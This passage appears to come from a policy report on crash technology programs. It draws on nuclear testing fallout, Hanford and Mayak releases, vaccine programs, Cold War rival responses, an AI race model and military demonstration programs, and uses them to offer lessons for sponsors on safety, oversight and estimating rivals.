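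The Bravo explosion lifted about ten million tons of pulverized coral. Its cloud spread to roughly 100 miles across, and coarse particles fell from the top within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb of the expected size would also have contaminated the inhabited islands, because the cloud from a later seven-megaton test was nearly as high and 45 miles wide after ten minutes.

The planners had added safety margins by doubling the period in which they expected significant fallout from six hours to twelve, allowing for smaller particles, and widening the danger zone. But these margins all depended on the same assumption about the stratosphere, so they failed together. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled the 1952 clouds, had reported possible fallout from the stratosphere, but the task force regarded this as an academic question.

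In 1952 officials moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll before the test, because they did not know what the fallout would do. In 1954 the task force thought evacuation unnecessary, and the US Pacific command thought it politically undesirable. The device was ready in late February, when the winds were somewhat better, but the task force had orders not to fire before March 1.

By that afternoon, an automatic monitor at the task force's weather station on Rongerik had exceeded its maximum reading of 100 milliroentgens an hour. (A milliroentgen is a thousandth of a roentgen, an old unit of radiation exposure.) Commanders doubted the reading because an aircraft they believed was near the island had reported nothing, but the aircraft had changed its route. They ordered two more survey flights that evening, but the messages sat in the radio room for about twelve hours. When a team reached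 Rongelap on the second evening, the level in the village was still 1,400 milliroentgens an hour.

| Place | People | Estimated exposure (roentgens) | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 130 | March 3 |
| Ailinginae (a fishing party) | 18 | 80 | March 3 |
| Rongerik (American servicemen) | 28 | 78 | March 2 |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | March 4 |
| Ailuk | About 401 | 13 | None |

The limit for task force personnel was 3.9 roentgens. Many people from Rongelap suffered skin burns and hair loss, and their blood counts fell. Commanders left the people of Ailuk in place, partly because their expected exposure was below the limit for the crews who flew through the clouds to take samples. Those crews were specially trained volunteers. Two destroyers were available for an evacuation, which Kunkle and Ristvet estimate would have cut the islanders' lifetime exposure by about two thirds. Landing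 boats through the surf was also dangerous, however.

The Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, was about 85 miles from the explosion and outside the official danger area, which the task force had drawn mainly to keep out spies. The crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. American doctors blamed infection from repeated transfusions, which he needed only because the ash had fallen on him.

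Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that an unexpected shift in the wind had caused the contamination. The task force's scientists objected because the forecast had been within its normal error. Strauss also suggested privately that the boat was a Soviet spy ship. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* reports that the islanders petitioned in May for an end to the tests. American testing in the islands nevertheless continued until 1958.

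The long-term harm is harder to count. In *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007) report screening 3,709 Marshallese born before the test and diagnosing 30 thyroid cancers. Some of these would have occurred anyway, and screening itself raises the number diagnosed.

### Hanford

The managers of the Hanford plutonium factory in Washington State knew from the beginning that their main hazard was radioactive iodine-131, which escaped through the chimneys when workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so letting the fuel stand for 40 days before dissolving it cuts the release by a factor of 32, and 80 days cuts it by about 1,000.

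In the first years, Hanford dissolved the fuel after only a few days. It released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947. The National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, a review of attempts to reconstruct the releases, says they were so large mainly because of the urgency of recovering plutonium.

Storing fuel longer would have delayed production only once. If a factory receives fuel every day and starts storing each batch for another 40 days, its output stops for 40 days and then returns to the old rate, though it needs more storage. In early 1945, a pause of that length could have delayed the first plutonium bombs, which the United States exploded in July and August. The argument for haste was much weaker after the war ended, yet releases stayed high until 1947.

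Hanford's scientists did not yet know that people would absorb most of the iodine by drinking milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. Young children in three nearby counties received the highest doses, according to *About Exposure to I-131*, a guide for residents from the US health agency ATSDR. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study later examined 3,440 people who had lived near the plant as children and found no link between their estimated dose and thyroid disease. That result is reassuring, but the researchers had to reconstruct the doses decades later, so they could have missed a small effect.

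ACHRE, a committee President Clinton appointed in 1994 to examine secret radiation experiments, describes how secrecy made it harder to protect people. During the war, the contractor running Hanford proposed a practice evacuation, but General Groves refused because it would have revealed too much about the project. In 1946 a Hanford biologist measured iodine in farm animals while pretending to be from the Department of Agriculture, so that the farmers would not learn what he was looking for. In 1954 managers discussed whether they might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing, but for many years they gave the public no figures on how contaminated the fish were.

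Some of this secrecy had a military purpose, since a foreign government could have estimated plutonium production from river contamination figures. But Goodman, who studied deliberate releases for ACHRE, writes that the Atomic Energy Commission's insurance branch also had a formal role in declassification, to protect the agency and its officials from legal claims.

In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 in a single night, to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium factories. Workers used fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and switched off the equipment that cleaned the exhaust. The weather was worse than planned, and much more of the iodine settled nearby than expected. Jack Healy, who decided to go ahead, worked in Hanford's own radiation safety division. Hanford's manager reported only afterward that the division would resist a repeat. The release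 remained secret until 1986.

The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* reports that ACHRE concluded that those who carried out the deliberate releases understood at the time that they had a duty to limit risk, so holding them to that duty does not mean judging them by later standards.

Hanford is also evidence that a weapons program can improve its safety while the pressure to produce continues. In 1947 a panel appointed by the new Atomic Energy Commission found that wartime levels of risk were no longer justified. Hanford let its fuel cool for longer and installed scrubbers and filters. By 1949 its normal daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak.

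### Mayak

The Soviet Union's first plutonium complex, Mayak, started its first reactor in the Ural Mountains in June 1948. From 1949 to 1956 it discharged liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that people used for drinking, fishing and watering cattle. In 1950 there were 41 villages downstream. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) puts the total radioactivity released at more than 100 petabecquerels, or about 2.7 million curies. That figure can't be compared directly with Hanford's, because the waste contained different radioactive materials, some of which last for decades.

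About 98% of this radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949, so nearly all the dumping happened after the program had met its most urgent goal.

Officials began restricting use of the river in 1951 and moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1961. By then the villagers had already received most of their dose. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, compared with the two or three millisieverts a year that people typically receive from natural sources. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 30,000 people exposed along the river.

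Mayak also stored its most radioactive waste in tanks, which needed constant cooling because the waste produced heat. In September 1957 the cooling of one tank failed and it exploded, an event now known as the Kyshtym accident, after a nearby town. About nine tenths of the radioactivity fell close to the site. The rest drifted northeast over an area with 270,000 inhabitants, of whom the authorities evacuated about 10,200. Standring and colleagues give an average bone marrow dose of 570 millisieverts for the 1,054 people in the three nearest villages. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of people in Mayak's company town, quotes estimates of 650 to 1,300 milligrays for external radiation in the worst-affected villages. The two units are roughly equivalent for this kind of radiation, so the estimates differ by up to about a factor of two.

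The full history became public only in the 1990s, and American and Russian scientists then jointly studied the health of Mayak's workers and neighbors for almost thirty years. The US Department of Energy stopped funding the work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025).

### The 1976 swine flu program

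In early 1976 a new influenza virus, related to one found in pigs, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On March 24 President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard examined the program at the health secretary's request and published their report, *The Swine Flu Affair*, in 1978. They mainly criticized officials for deciding more than they needed to. Officials had to order the vaccine in March because manufacturing takes months, but they could have stockpiled it and waited to see whether the virus appeared anywhere else before deciding whether to use it.

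The two decisions stayed together partly because officials at the Centers for Disease Control, wanting to persuade the president to act, presented him with a single plan. Neustadt and Fineberg also found that no one had made the experts state the odds. Their private estimates of the chance of an epidemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, but the White House heard mainly that an epidemic was possible. Nobody specified what evidence would lead the government to reconsider.

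Vaccination began on October 1, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine, but no epidemic came. In December the government suspended the program after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues reported in 1979 that 532 people had developed the syndrome after vaccination, though some would have developed it anyway. They estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases.

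David Sencer, who had directed the Centers for Disease Control, later defended the choice. In 2006, he and his colleague Donald Millar argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Influenza can cross a country faster than doctors can vaccinate people, so a stockpile would have saved fewer people than vaccination in advance.

A rough calculation supports part of this defense. Suppose that in a real epidemic, vaccinating early would have saved 20,000 more lives than releasing a stockpile. If 5% of the 400 extra patients died, the vaccine would have killed about 20 people. Counting only deaths, vaccinating early was worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic was above 1 in 1,000. The experts' estimates in March were far above that. By October, after months without another outbreak, the chance was lower, but nobody was responsible for working out how much lower.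 The calculation leaves out the people the syndrome disabled and the public trust the program lost.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the US government separated the decision to make a vaccine from the decision to use it. Officials had made the two together in 1976. A vaccine company normally waits for trial results before paying for large-scale production, because most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed paid companies to manufacture vaccines, or promised to buy them, while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away.

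In August 2020, Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, two of the program's leaders, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had set out to back two candidates from each of four vaccine technologies, to reduce the risk that a problem with one would stop the program.

The program kept the large trials. Pfizer's had about 43,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, and about half the volunteers in each received a placebo. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which did not run Warp Speed, decided whether to authorize the vaccines. In October 2020 it told companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose. The White House had resisted this requirement, which effectively ruled out authorization before the November presidential election. The agency authorized both vaccines in December.

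The trials also paused when a possible safety problem appeared. AstraZeneca's American trial halted for more than six weeks after a participant fell ill, and Johnson & Johnson's halted for eleven days. Because other candidates continued in the meantime, a pause in one trial did not delay the whole program.

Large trials still miss rare side effects. If a vaccine causes harm in one person per 100,000, a trial that gives it to 15,000 people has about an 86% chance of producing no cases. Warp Speed therefore also depended on monitoring after authorization. In April 2021 health agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

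Some of the money was wasted. A contractor's factory in Baltimore contaminated about 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's, and congressional investigators later estimated that nearly 400 million doses from the contractor had to be destroyed. But the factory could not ship doses without the FDA's permission, so the contaminated batch never reached patients. The cost of the unusable vaccine was small compared with the toll of COVID-19, which was killing about 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021.

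### Do crash programs always neglect safety?

Warp Speed shows that crash programs don't always outrun their safety work, but it is much weaker evidence that a program with immature science can be safe. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which viral protein to target. Vaccine regulators also had decades of experience with trials and a good idea of which side effects to look for. By contrast, the planners of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had data from only one comparable explosion.

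The nuclear programs also showed restraint at times. Hanford cut its emissions sharply during the arms race. Later in the 1954 test series, the task force canceled two tests because earlier results had made them pointless, even though both bombs were ready. Urgency cannot explain all the dumping at Mayak, since the worst of it came after the first successful bomb.

Accidents also make programs famous, so a list of well-known cases overstates how often safety fails. Some crash programs, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, had little capacity to cause physical harm. A fair test would compare crash programs with slower ones that handled equally dangerous materials, which these cases do not do. They do suggest that it matters whether someone outside the program can stop it, as the FDA could by refusing a vaccine. The villagers along the Techa River had no regulator to appeal to.

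### Rules for a sponsor

One possible lesson of the swine flu program is to separate the decisions to develop, produce and use a technology. For each decision, the sponsor can write down the deadline and what it expects to know by then. Separating the decisions is fairly easy when the product can be stored, as a vaccine can. It is harder when building the technology is dangerous, because the first full-scale test may already expose outsiders to the danger. In that case the sponsor should treat the test as use and require the same approval for it.

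Safety staff need the power to stop work and a budget that the program's managers cannot cut. Hanford had a capable radiation safety division, but one of its members approved the 1949 release. A veto works better if the people who hold it report to someone outside the program and do not help run its experiments. Separating the roles can take a long time. Congress did not divide the Atomic Energy Commission until 1974, and the split gave civilian reactors a separate regulator but left the weapons plants largely in charge of their own safety.

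Safety officers with a veto may use it too often, since they take the blame for accidents and get no credit for progress. A sponsor can limit this by requiring a written reason for each veto and a decision within a fixed time. It can also let a senior official overrule the veto, provided the official signs the order and records why. An independent budget helps too, because safety staff who can pay for measurements are less likely to block work just because the risk is unknown. Before Castle Bravo, the best use of such a budget would have been to find the 95% of the fallout from 1952 that was still unaccounted for.

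Redundancy is also worth paying for. As with parallel approaches, though, a backup helps little if it relies on the same assumptions as the original. The Bravo planners would have gained more from evacuating the nearest islands, or keeping ships beside them, than from adding another safety margin to their fallout model. A second radiation monitor with a higher range would have cost very little.

The sponsor should also apply its staff exposure limits, or stricter ones, to outsiders, since they have not volunteered, and it should warn them of hazards. ACHRE pointed out that a government can tell people a hazard exists while keeping the purpose and design of a test secret. Once scientists understood that the milk was dangerous, farmers near Hanford could have kept their children from drinking it without knowing how much plutonium the factory made.

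## Estimating how rival states will respond

Sponsors often point to a rival to justify haste and the extra danger it brings. To judge that argument, a reviewer needs to know what the rival is doing now and what it will do once it learns of the program. Officials have often been badly wrong about both.

A rival can respond in five main ways, and it may try several at once.

| Response | Signs | Example |
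|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Budgets, hiring and publications stay as they were | Soviet planners in the months after President Reagan's 1983 missile defense speech |
| Imitate | New institutes, orders for the same equipment, specialists who stop publishing | Britain's Alvey programme, after Japan's Fifth Generation |
| Counter cheaply | Studies of the program's weak points, tests of decoys | Soviet plans of 1987 for defeating missile defenses |
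| Sabotage | Break-ins, attacks on suppliers, false reports | The 1943 raid on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for German reactor research |
| Bargain | Offers to limit tests or accept inspectors | Soviet offers at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 |

A rival's behavior is easy to misread. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. He was right, but scientists also stop publishing when they lose interest in a subject. In August 1983, five months after Reagan's speech announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Soviet Union proposed a ban on space weapons and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons. Podvig shows in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that these moves mostly continued an older Soviet campaign, though they look like bargaining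 over missile defense.

### Foreign reactions to the Fifth Generation

Japan presented its plan for Fifth Generation computers at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and invited other countries to discuss taking part. Several set up their own programs instead. The Japanese and British figures below come from *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development*, a 1985 study by the Office of Technology Assessment. The others are commonly quoted round figures.

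| Program | Who paid | Start | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | 1982 | $450 million planned for the first five years |
| MCC | American computer and chip companies | 1983 | Roughly $65 million a year by the mid-1980s |
| Strategic Computing | US military (DARPA) | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey | British government and industry | 1983 | £350 million (about $500 million) over five years |
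| ESPRIT | European Community and industry | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU (about $1.2 billion) over five years |

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was the most direct reply to Japan. Ten competing companies founded it to upstage Japan, according to *A review of progress at MCC* (Fischetti, 1986), and Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that it would concentrate on the areas Japan had targeted. By 1986 "beating Japan" was no longer among its objectives. MCC had given its members a tool for building expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Its database machine was only reaching the prototype stage, according to *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs* in the Los Angeles Times.

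Japan's influence on the American military program is harder to isolate. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the program's founding plan, justifies the effort by citing defense problems and recent advances in artificial intelligence and microelectronics. The Japanese project probably helped DARPA's managers get funding for work they already wanted to do.

The British delegation returned from Tokyo worried about Japan and about how strongly American companies would react to it. The committee that planned the British program wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of industrial research, but ministers agreed to pay only half. Spending was then slow. In July 1985 a minister told Parliament that the government had allocated £133 million of its £200 million share to 192 projects, which had spent £10 million (Hansard, 1985). Anyone judging the British response by its announced budget would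 have thought it much further along than it was.

The fear of Japan had some basis. From 1976 the Japanese government and seven companies had put about $350 million into a joint project on chip manufacturing, and Japanese firms went on to take much of the world market for memory chips. But in computers, Japan was still far behind. American production in 1982 was worth $33.6 billion and Japan's $7.2 billion. Japanese output was growing by 21% a year and American output by 12%. Even at those rates, Japan would have needed about twenty years to catch up.

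The Fifth Generation project was also smaller than Japan's rivals believed. Its final cost was ¥54 billion, or about $225 million at the exchange rates of the early 1980s. Foreign governments had expected Japan to spend twice that in the first five years alone. The project's special computers sold poorly. Japanese chipmakers were real competitors, but the fear that Japan would take over computing with machines that reason proved unfounded.

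The responses may have been worthwhile anyway. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven recalls that European companies and universities had hardly worked together before the Tokyo conference. Afterwards, government money normally went to joint research, and his own university, University College London, worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. He was writing for the Japanese project's own evaluation, which was unlikely to dwell on failures. If better cooperation was the main benefit, though, European governments could have achieved it without basing their research topics on Japan's.

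### The Soviet response to missile defense

For years, historians of SDI had to rely almost entirely on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defense industry, to reconstruct what the Soviet government approved.

The Soviet Union at first did very little in response to Reagan's missile defense proposal. The commission that oversaw Soviet military industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with the proposal. A panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov then studied lasers and particle beams and concluded that even prototype weapons were unlikely before about 2000. American physicists reached a similarly cautious view in 1987.

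Despite Velikhov's advice, Soviet weapons designers asked for a program to match the American one. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages, D-20 for ground-based defenses and SK-1000 for space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country decided to build a full defense.

Most of these projects were older than SDI. The designers put nearly every Soviet space program into SK-1000, including the Mir space station, probably because the anti-SDI label made funding more secure. An American analyst who added up the budgets would have greatly overestimated how much SDI had changed Soviet spending.

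Imitation lost favor within two years. The most advanced project was Skif, a spacecraft meant to carry a laser. In February 1987 officials canceled any experiments resembling weapons tests that were planned for its first flight, probably because Soviet diplomats were trying to get such tests banned. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit that May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

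Soviet leaders turned to cheaper measures. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American missile defense. The measures planned afterward, most of which relied on proven technology, included engines that burn for a shorter time, missiles that rotate so that a laser cannot keep heating one spot, better decoys, and weapons to destroy the defense's satellites.

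Soviet planners estimated that one package of countermeasures, mainly anti-satellite weapons, would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. The second comparison makes the package look too cheap, because SK-1000 included much that was unrelated to SDI. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable. But even if the 5% figure is several times too low, countering the American system would still have cost much less than copying it.

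In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, argued that the United States should deploy a defense only if adding to it cost less than the extra weapons needed to overcome it. The same test works for other programs whose value depends on a rival's behavior. A sponsor can ask a separate team to find the cheapest way to make the finished technology useless and estimate what that would cost.

The Soviet Union kept most of its missile countermeasures on paper, in case arms control failed. But some of the work continued after SDI ended. The Soviets tested a gliding warhead in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, this time in response to a newer American missile defense.

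Supporters of SDI claim that it helped end the Cold War by confronting Soviet leaders with a competition they could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, believes it played some part, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The best evidence for this view is the Reykjavik summit, where Soviet negotiators offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI, so they clearly took the program seriously.

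Podvig draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. In his account, SDI delayed agreement, and talks moved forward once Soviet leaders were confident they could defeat it cheaply. They stopped insisting on limits on SDI, and in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. He also argues that SDI did not noticeably strain the Soviet economy, since few of the Soviet projects to counter it were new and most never got beyond studies.

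Kataev's papers are strong evidence about weapons programs but weaker evidence about Mikhail Gorbachev's private fears. SDI may have added to his sense that the country was falling behind in technology. But the papers make it very unlikely that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to match SDI, the version of the claim a sponsor would most like to repeat.

### Rivals that were not racing

A government can also rush to beat a rival that is not racing it. Some writers on AI policy think this happened with the Manhattan Project and the American missile buildup of the late 1950s. In both cases, very able people hurried to build terrible weapons because they wrongly believed an enemy was about to get them first. How much they were at fault depends on what they could have known.

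The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the start. German chemists had discovered fission, and the German army had been funding uranium research since 1939. Roosevelt approved a serious American effort in October 1941, and Germany did not decide against a similar effort until June 1942, mainly because its experts thought a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The Allies did not know about this decision when they began building their factories.

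The case for continuing the Manhattan Project is more doubtful. British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb project, and American investigators in Strasbourg found documents that November confirming this. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, the only scientist to resign because there was no German bomb to deter. By then the project had factories, a large staff and another possible target in Japan. Its leaders had never agreed on what they would do if the original reason for the project disappeared.

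Governments can imagine rivals that don't exist, but they can also underestimate real ones. The Soviet Union, like Germany a possible rival, began a small bomb project during the war, and spies supplied it with American designs. Its first test, in 1949, came about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely.

The evidence for a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor was mixed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, more than a year before the first fully successful American test. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence then forecast several hundred Soviet missiles by about 1961. In September 1961, analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, while the United States had about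 forty.

The Soviet tests showed that the country could build such missiles, but Americans had no good evidence that it was building many. Army and Navy intelligence had argued for lower estimates, and President Eisenhower doubted the gap and resisted some demands for more weapons. A reasonable official could have feared a gap in 1958 but should have been much less sure by 1960. The United States continued its buildup even after learning the truth, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to offset the American lead cheaply.

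The reported Soviet nuclear bomber had the least evidence behind it. On December 1, 1958, Aviation Week published "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber", with details of the engines. The chairman of a congressional subcommittee on atomic energy demanded a vigorous push to finish the American nuclear aircraft, according to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*. The French newspaper *Le Figaro* noted the next day that the story had appeared just as Eisenhower was about to review military spending.

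Eisenhower told reporters on December 10 that no reliable evidence supported the story. In the history *Swallow and Caspian Sea*, the former CIA analyst Garthoff (2016) compares the story with the secret intelligence estimates of the time, which predicted that the Soviets might fly a reactor on a test aircraft within a few years. Air Force intelligence repeatedly dissented, and in 1958 wrote that a nuclear propulsion system could already be in flight tests. The Air Force was also one of the main backers of the American nuclear aircraft. In 1959 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission testified that he knew of nobody in the government with dependable information on the Soviet program.

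The aircraft that observers had seen near Moscow was real, but it was an ordinary jet bomber. Aviation Week's *1958*, a retrospective on the story, calls it an elaborate hoax and acknowledges that it helped keep the American program funded for a few more years. The United States was spending about $100 million a year on its nuclear aircraft, according to Time's *Armed Forces*, and President Kennedy ended the program 28 months after the article appeared, so the delay cost around $230 million at most. The article was only partly responsible, because the program's supporters in Congress and the Air Force had fought off cancellation the same year it was published.

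The Soviet Union did have a nuclear aircraft program, partly because of the American one. Between 1955 and 1957 the US Air Force flew a bomber with a working reactor on board to test its radiation shielding. The reactor did not power the plane, but Soviet intelligence took one of the flights as a major step toward a nuclear-powered bomber, and the Soviets gave new urgency to a project they had neglected. In 1961 they flew a reactor on a bomber of their own, found the shielding problem too difficult and gave up, a few months after the Americans did.

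Garthoff also finds that American estimates of the Soviet program tracked how the American program was faring more closely than they tracked the evidence. Analysts became more skeptical as Washington lost interest in its own aircraft. A reviewer should therefore ask who produced an estimate of a rival and whether they would gain from a high one. It also helps to ask whether the evidence shows interest, an actual program, or a program that works, because advocates tend to treat a rival's interest as proof that its program works. New information can change the decision if the sponsor has already set a date to revisit it.

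### A model of racing and safety

A race can make a technology more dangerous even when every competitor is sensible. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, who wins depends more on capability than on skipping precautions.

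A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more than losing, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has only added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. For two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1, safety is 0.5, so the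 chance of disaster is 50%.

The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases. Its last three columns give the chance of disaster when teams know different amounts about capability.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
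| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the danger is greater when the race is close. But knowing more is sometimes safer than knowing less: in the third row, where the teams are less hostile, it is safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

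This result should not discourage a government from finding out whether it has a rival. In the model, "information" means knowledge of capabilities, and every team already knows how many others are racing. A team with no rivals has no reason to take risks, so it would choose complete safety. If it wrongly believes that it faces one bitter enemy, it chooses s = 0.5 under the first row's conditions and creates a needless 50% chance of disaster.

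Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They also point out that keeping capabilities secret can make trust harder to build, even where secrecy would reduce the risk in the model.

The model assumes that all teams agree on how dangerous the technology is, that safety work always slows a team down, and that teams cannot inspect or negotiate with their rivals, so its percentages are not forecasts. Real teams often disagree about the danger, and the one that sees the least danger will take the fewest precautions. But some safety work also makes a technology more useful, and then a race does less harm than the model predicts.

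### What a head start is worth

The effect of a rival's response is easier to see in months. Suppose a government would succeed in 60 months without a crash program, and its rival in 66. A crash program would let the government succeed 12 months sooner. But there is a two-thirds chance that the rival would react by spending more or copying, and so succeed 9 months sooner itself.

| Months from now | No crash program | Crash program, rival does not react | Crash program, rival reacts | Crash program, average |
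|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government succeeds | 60 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Rival succeeds | 66 | 66 | 57 | 60 |
| Government's lead | 6 | 18 | 9 | 12 |

The government's expected lead grows by 6 months, but the time for safety research before its first success shrinks by 12 months. If the rival reacts, which is the more likely case, the lead grows by only 3 months.

Supporters of the program can reply that the government could use its lead for safety work. It could finish the technology, keep it out of use and study it until the rival was about to succeed. Safety research could then continue until the rival's date, which has moved from 66 months to an average of 60. The government still loses 6 months of research time, and working faster cannot recover it, because only a slower rival would move that date later.

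But a month spent studying the finished technology may be worth more than a month of earlier research, because researchers can test the real thing. If it is worth k ordinary months, safety research is worth 60 + 6k months without the program and 48 + 12k with it, so the program helps only if k is more than 2. That threshold rises to 4 if the rival is certain to react and falls to 1 if it is certain not to.

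This defense also depends on the government using its lead for safety. The United States was four years ahead of the Soviet Union in 1945, yet Hanford's iodine releases stayed high until 1947. A sponsor that plans to slow down once it is ahead should write down in advance how large a lead is enough and who will order the slowdown.

The result also depends on the rival's behavior. If the rival reacts by stealing designs and gains 18 months instead of 9, its average gain is 12 months and the expected lead does not grow. If the rival was never racing and would have needed ten years, the government already had a five-year lead. The program would then give up a year of safety research to extend a lead that was already long enough.

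## Judging demonstrations and deciding when to stop

Once a program is running, its sponsor follows its progress largely through demonstrations. When a vehicle steers itself along a road or an interceptor hits a missile over the Pacific, officials have to decide whether the result justifies another year of funding, which the people who ran the demonstration usually need.

### How to read a demonstration

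As with a readiness test, managers should set the task, conditions, and passing score before a demonstration. They should also report every attempt. If a machine succeeds 30% of the time and its builders show the sponsor only the best of ten attempts, the sponsor has a 97% chance of seeing a success.

Some staging is reasonable. Engineers start with a dry road or a bright target because they learn little from a test that fails for several reasons at once. But the sponsor needs a list of these aids that shows which would be missing in real use.

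An honest and difficult test can still fail to address the main doubt about a program, because teams like to show the part that works. Before a demonstration, a reviewer can ask which unknown is most likely to make the program fail, and whether a failed demonstration would change anyone's plans, since a demonstration is publicity if no result would change them.

### Strategic Computing

Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the main history of DARPA's ten-year, $1 billion program of the same name. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its support. The official in charge reasoned that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help DARPA's enemies.

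Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance computing in general, but Robert Cooper, the agency's director, needed something Congress would pay for. Their plan was structured as a pyramid. Shared services such as chip manufacturing formed the base. Better chips would go into parallel computers, which would run artificial intelligence software for vision, speech and reasoning. At the top, the software would control a driverless vehicle for the Army, assist Air Force pilots and help the Navy manage battles.

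The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the most public part. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built it near Denver. It was a large box on eight wheels, with a camera and a laser range finder. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometer of road at walking pace. By 1987 it could drive several kilometers at up to about 20 kilometers an hour.

DARPA had set targets for speed and distance in advance, which was good practice. But the vehicle drove on a road its engineers knew well, and it found the road's edges mainly by comparing colors and brightness, so shadows, low sun and mud on the asphalt could all confuse it. Following a familiar road gave little evidence about the hardest unknown, whether a computer could make sense of an unfamiliar scene.

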